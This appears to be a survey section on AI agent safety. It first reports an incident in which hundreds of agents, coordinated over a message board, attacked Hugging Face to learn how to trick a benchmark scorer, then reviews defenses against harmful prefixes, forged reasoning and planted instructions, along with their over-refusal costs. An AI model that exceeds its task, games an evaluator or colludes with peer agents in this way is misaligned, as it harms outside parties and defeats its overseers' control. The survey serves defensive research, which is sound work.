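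Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but thought it would help the group. According to Gizmodo, a few considered alerting OpenAI's staff, but none did.

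Agents also gave orders on the board, so what looks like contagion may partly be agents following instructions. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents pressed reluctant ones to risk their own tasks for the group. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, conclude that agents gave the board about as much authority as a developer's or system message, although they read it through their tools. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they followed the coordinator's assignments.

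Some habits spread by example. One agent looked at a peer's mailbox, a folder for messages to that peer, and decided to make its own because a mailbox would be easier to read than the whole board. That was a sensible reason, so the agent may have been learning from the example instead of conforming. The board also let work outlast the agents that began it. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents continued the same efforts.

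Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, although the transcripts weren't addressed to it and gave it no instructions. The investigators didn't measure how often this happened, but the observation suggests that a model can be influenced by another agent's record even when its task is only to review it.

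Training should have made attacks on outside companies rare. To show that the board brought this behavior back, one would need to know how often the same agents would have attacked a company without it. The investigators didn't have that comparison because the main set of transcripts OpenAI gave them covered only agents that had used the board. Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as specified and were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't test.

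The board also gave agents login details and working methods they would otherwise have lacked. An isolated agent might have been equally willing to attack Hugging Face but unable to. A fair test would give one set of isolated agents the same tools and information in a neutral document. A second set would get the messages showing peers already taking part, with the assignments removed. If the second set attacked more often, the peers' example would be the likely cause.

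## Ways to make a model stop after a bad start

Once an agent's context contains a bad step, the agent has to change course partway instead of refusing at the outset. Most research on this problem deals with a simpler case, a chat reply with a harmful opening. Several methods work well in that case, but researchers have tested few of them on agents.

### Training on replies that turn around

Qi and colleagues built training examples to give a model practice at recovering from a bad opening. Each example pairs a harmful request with a reply that starts with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. In one, the reply starts listing bomb-making steps, stops in the middle of step one and continues "I cannot fulfill your request." The model learns to predict only the refusal, so it gets no practice at writing the harmful part.

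In half of the cases $k$ is zero, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimizes

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is the model's original answer to it. The second term is there to keep the model useful.

With only 256 harmful examples, this method cut the success rate of a five-token harmful prefix on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token prefix from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted attacks that weren't in the training data, such as sampling many replies at unusual settings. Its win rate against an older model on a general test of instruction following fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

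That test missed a larger drawback. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared recovery training with its own method on five models. It used six kinds of jailbreak and 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Each cell gives results for the original model, the model after recovery training and the model after the paper's method.

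| Model | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% / 30% / 46% | 14.2% / 2.2% / 1.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% / 26% / 92% | 10.9% / 2.2% / 0.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% / 40% / 88% | 40.9% / 2.6% / 1.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% / 100% / 76% | 47.5% / 39.6% / 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% / 98% / 96% | 28.5% / 9.0% / 1.1% |

Recovery training made three of the models refuse most of the harmless requests. Gemma2-9B did not have this problem, but it also gained little protection. Qwen2.5-14B gained protection without refusing more, though its score for conversation quality fell from 7.0 to 4.8 out of 10. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest prompts in that method's training data.

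Recovery training also protects a model less well when the harmful opening is longer than those it practiced on. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced much longer openings, taken from the answers of a deliberately misaligned GPT model, onto a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B. After 500 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. Fifty steps of further training on ordinary instructions cut refusals after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%, so a developer could remove the protection by accident when adapting such a model to a new job.

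### Putting the turn marker back

Any-Depth Alignment inserts a second copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, partway through a reply, without changing the model's weights. During safety training, refusals usually come right after this marker. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the model might therefore associate the marker with judging the request, and that repeating it would make the model judge the request again.

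The simpler version works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply so far.
2. It adds the assistant marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the real reply with it. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues.

The second version skips the extra writing and uses a simple classifier to detect harmful replies from the model's internal activity at the inserted marker. As the reply grew longer, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart at the marker but harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. The model apparently represents the harm internally while it continues the text, but this signal is readable mainly at the marker.

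After 500 harmful tokens, the writing version raised Gemma-2-9B's refusals from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier raised them to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening, but with the writing version it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. The writing version worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model. The classifier still worked on those models, but it needs access to the model's internal activity.

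The check reduced usefulness only slightly. On XSTest, the writing version stopped 6.2% of Gemma's replies and the classifier stopped 0.4%. These figures seem to include only the check's own false alarms, since Gemma without a defense refused 14.0% of the same requests.

This method is of limited use for agents because the model already reads a fresh marker after a tool output, a stored memory or a message from another agent, before it responds. Thefts still followed forged reasoning in web pages despite that marker.

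The classifier might still be useful if it ran just before an agent acts, which Zhang and colleagues suggest but haven't tested. It would need different training, because they trained it on harmful and harmless conversations. Whether uploading a file is harmful depends on who asked for it, and the text of the command may look the same either way.

### Redundant refusals

Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, starts from the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction disables refusal, and all six jailbreaks they studied usually weaken it. They call this design fail-open because the model complies when one part fails. Fail-closed alignment is meant to give the model several independent ways to refuse.

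Training runs for ten rounds. In each, the software finds a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model and adds it to the list of earlier ones. It then removes the whole list from the model's activity and trains the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, the removal turns the activity $h$ into

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

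Since the old directions are gone, the model has to build a new one. In Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions at the end raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

The average success rate of forced prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across the five models. The rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B, which contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points. Llama3-8B was also the model that the method protected best against jailbreaks in the prompt. So a model can have well-protected refusals and still continue a bad opening, which fits Kwon's view that prefixes work mainly through ordinary continuation. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need explicit training on prefixes.

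*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support this. SafeThinker sorts requests with a small classifier. It refuses those that look harmful and sends those that look safe to a "twin" of the model, trained with Qi and colleagues' recipe. For uncertain requests, it compares the original model and the twin at every token and lets the twin take over when they disagree strongly.

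On Llama-3-8B, SafeThinker reduced the success rate of forced prefixes from 68.5–81.5% to 3.3–5.5%, which is sound evidence that the system resists them. But the twin alone did better, at 0.6%, so most of the resistance comes from recovery training, and sorting slightly weakened the defense. Sorting did help against some jailbreaks in the prompt. It may also preserve usefulness, but the comparison of components doesn't cover that.

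### Practice on flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to scratchpads, using reinforcement learning instead of fixed refusals. Their training still worked when an attacker told the model to disregard its discussion so far and inserted the flawed opening again. After three such rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered safely 97.4% of the time with their training, compared with 69.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

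*Self-ReSET* trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. During training, a guard model checks the scratchpad, cuts it at the first unsafe point and saves the piece. The model later continues from that piece and is rewarded for a safe answer. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe responses to one set of jailbreaks from 56.0% to 95.1%. Peng and colleagues' method reached 80.2%, slightly less than ordinary reinforcement learning.

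Models still often fail to stop when the bad start is subtle reasoning. One test gives them scratchpads that play down the seriousness of a request step by step. Two small DeepSeek models trained with *Self-ReSET* gave safe answers 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2% and 10.5% after Peng and colleagues' training. An agent is more likely to encounter this kind of text than an openly harmful opening, since a forged or self-written excuse usually sounds reasonable.

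Both methods reward the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a reward for the reasoning itself, so that a model can't get the full reward for a safe answer that follows harmful reasoning. This loophole is worse for agents, because an agent can take a harmful action and then write a harmless final message.

### Refusing in words and refusing to act

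Any method that teaches a model to write refusals relies on the refusal also governing its tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on five open-weight models. They wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with matching versions for plain chat and for a model with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because the model had left a required approval blank.

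When a model refused a harmful request in chat, it still made an unsafe call on the matching request with tools between 10% and 52% of the time. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat (75% and 76%), but their rates of unsafe calls were 52% and 23%. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, because the versions with tools named the tool to use.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the refusal direction that Coalson and Hong's method builds on. In four of the five models, it was less active when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Strengthening it further nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. A fail-closed agent might therefore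 be safer simply because it does less, but nobody has tested one.

### Agents trained on their own failures

The methods with actual results on agents train on whole trajectories. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) had an agent attempt tasks and collected its failures, which included unsafe actions, following planted instructions and needless refusals. The same model was then shown each failed attempt with an explanation of what went wrong, and it proposed several repairs. Where possible, the software reset the environment and ran each repair. It rejected repairs that were unhelpful, refused too broadly or broke the format, and trained the model on the best of the rest.

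After two rounds, the success rate of planted orders against Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and the agent completed 39.2% of its assigned tasks under attack, up from 13.2%. Compliance with harmful tasks on another benchmark fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. Needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Four other models improved by similar amounts.

However, over half of the planted orders still succeeded. The training also doesn't teach the model to stop partway, because each repair is a complete new attempt from a clean start. An agent that has already sent an email can't go back to a clean start. The model already complied with 72% of harmful tasks, so it had little suppressed behavior for a bad start to bring back. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from ordinary safety training that the model had lacked.

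*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) comes closer to giving agents practice at stopping. It trains them to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse, and they can refuse at any step. The training halved Qwen2.5-7B's score on harmful tasks and raised refusal of planted instructions by up to 25 percentage points, though the gains varied by model. It also nearly doubled the number of harmless tasks that a small Qwen3 model completed. The safety check could be the weak point, since Struppek and colleagues bypassed a similar check in GPT-OSS by forging a completed one in its scratchpad.

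### Building the source into the text

A different approach is to tell the model who wrote each token. Ye and colleagues found that style usually outweighs the role labels around a message. A model could instead receive the source with every token. It turns each token $w_t$ into a list of numbers, $E(w_t)$, before processing it, and a designer could add a second list for the source $s_t$:

$$v_t = E(w_t) + S(s_t).$$

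Every word of the same sentence would then look different to the model in a web page than in its own reply. In principle this also covers forced prefixes, if the software marks them as written by someone else.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for some separation of this kind. It argues that a model which represents all text in the same way can't reliably recover where the text came from, that attention lets untrusted text influence the model's decisions, and that no finite training set covers every rewording of an attack. It concludes that such models can't prevent prompt injection perfectly. Successful attacks could still be very rare, and the argument doesn't show how much a source signal would help an agent in practice.

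Training would still have to teach the model to use the signal. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that if each role always comes with the same kind of task during fine-tuning, the model can learn to go by the task and ignore the role. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough, because false data can still corrupt an agent's work, for instance by changing the values the agent passes to a tool.

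When an agent repeats a forged exception in its own reasoning, as one did in the Wikipedia experiment, a source signal would correctly label the new tokens as the agent's but lose their connection to the web page. The same happens with summaries and stored memories. A source signal also wouldn't help when a model invents its own excuse, because that text does come from the model.

### Where prefix methods should carry over

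Recovery training is most likely to work on text labeled as the assistant's, such as the scratchpad or the agent's earlier steps. The planted sabotage histories are the closest agent equivalent of Qi and colleagues' examples. Training on them would require a different ending, and the agent would need to be rewarded for reporting and repairing the damage as well as for stopping.

Teaching a model to refuse whenever harmful text came earlier is often wrong for tool outputs. An agent that reviews abuse reports, for example, has to read harmful text and keep working. Developers have easier options here, such as using a system message to mark a fetched page as untrusted evidence, or fetching the page before the request. Memory is harder to guard because the records that weakened refusals were bland advice with nothing harmful to detect. A check just before the action could still catch the harmful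 request itself.

Messages from peers and inherited work can pull an agent away from its assigned goal without containing anything harmful. Training a model to reject harmful content wouldn't teach it to reject an inherited portfolio of low-emission stocks that conflicts with its goal. Trajectory training could cover this if it rewarded the model for keeping to the assigned goal, but neither of the trajectory methods above was tested on inherited drift.

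### The cost of self-distrust

A model that learns to distrust its own earlier text may also abandon sound work. The XSTest results are one example. In another, Peng and colleagues gave flawed openings only to harmful prompts, and the model became less helpful on harmless requests as the share of prompts with such openings grew. Their full method, which also uses overcautious openings, avoids this loss of helpfulness. A warning about planted text had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.5 without any training, making it give up more of its genuine positions.

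Reasoning ability seems to hold up better. After Peng and colleagues' training, the Llama model solved 83.6% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 82.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Self-ReSET* also did not lower mathematics scores. But neither method used flawed openings for mathematics. Peng and colleagues leave that for future work, partly because many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong solution, which makes it hard to choose useful flaws.

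Ordinary agent training encourages models to continue rather than stop. *PALADIN* (2025) trains agents to keep going after tool failures such as timeouts, using over 50,000 trajectories with recoveries added. An agent needs to continue when a tool fails but stop when a rule has been broken, so it has to be able to tell the two situations apart.

None of these experiments hands an agent a sound, half-finished task and counts how often it throws the work away. That rate could decide whether a method is worth using, because bad starts are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in 1,000 has a bad start, and that training makes an agent correct 95% of bad starts and abandon 2% of sound ones. In 1,000 tasks it would correct about one bad start and abandon

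$$999 \times 0.02 \approx 20$$

sound tasks. A fair test would also have to separate caution from incompetence. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this by scoring task success, unsafe behavior and over-refusal separately, and by not counting an ordinary failure as a refusal without evidence from the trajectory.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the agent does next. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) prompts agents to quit when a situation looks risky. This needs no training, but quitting ends the task. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a separate guard model flags a proposed tool call, and the agent can either refuse or replace the call with a safer one that still serves the user's goal. If the agent replaces the call, a mistaken flag changes only one step, and the agent keeps the rest of its work.
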